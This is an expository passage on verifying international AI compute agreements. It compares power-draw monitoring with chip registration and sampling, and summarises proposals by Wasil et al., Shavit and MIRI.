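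Ordinary progress will have the same effect more slowly. If the efficiency of complete systems keeps improving by a factor of 1.34 a year, this run will need a tenth of the H100 power after about eight years, or around 2030. A hundredfold reduction would take until about 2038.

Better algorithms are a larger problem for monitoring than more efficient hardware. If the trends given earlier continue, the two together would reduce the power needed for a 15-megawatt training run to about 0.25 megawatts in three years, with most of the reduction coming from algorithms.

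The power used by the largest training runs has roughly doubled every year, so monitoring power should remain useful for finding whoever is at the frontier, at least while that growth continues. It will become much less useful for enforcing a fixed limit on operations or capability.

### What verification proposals assume

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways countries could check that others are keeping to an agreement on AI. Some, such as satellite imaging and energy monitoring, work from a distance. Others need inspectors inside data centres and chip factories, or chips that report their location and activity. Efficiency gains mainly weaken the methods that work from a distance.

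*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes monitoring large training runs through their chips instead of their power use. Each data-centre chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was training. Developers would keep enough information to prove how they had trained the model, and inspectors would check a sample of chips. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could collect a large number of unregistered ones. The proposal assumes that a large training run needs many specialised chips, and it does not cover consumer devices.

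The size of the sample depends on the speed of each chip. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and a prohibited run uses 29,500 of them, the number of H100s needed for 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, a random sample of 100 chips has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one used in the run. If each chip were ten times as fast, the run would need only 2,950, and inspectors would have to check about 1,000 for the same chance. If the chips were instead equally fast but used a tenth of the power, the sample would still be 100. Counting chips is therefore much less sensitive to energy efficiency than measuring power.

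The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, proposes a far stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would cap training at 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s running 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation would take about five years to reach the cap.

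A site of that size draws only about 28 kilowatts, so the plan depends on tracking chips from the start. Because clusters are measured in H100-equivalents, a chip counts for more if it is faster, but not if it is more efficient. The agreement would also prohibit research that made it harder to verify, which could include ways of training large models on unregistered hardware. This ban would address the problem directly, but it would be hard to enforce and could stop useful work on efficient computing.

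Tracking chips also has weaknesses. Companies have already bought millions of accelerators without any register, so inspectors would have to reconstruct the records from sales and shipments. The method also depends on only a few factories being able to make suitable chips. If ordinary factories could produce an alternative substrate capable of training large models, governments would have many more suppliers to watch. No alternative substrate has come close to this, so governments should have time to add new kinds of chip to a register before they matter.

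Power readings can still help to check a declaration. A site that declares 10,000 H100s should draw about 17.5 megawatts at full load, and a much higher reading would suggest undeclared equipment. Estimating a site's computing capacity from its power is less reliable, because it requires knowing how efficient the chips are. An inspector who assumed H100s at a site ten times as efficient would estimate a tenth of its true capacity.

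Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The peak-power figures that exporters already give BIS could help inspectors elsewhere compare GPU imports with power use.
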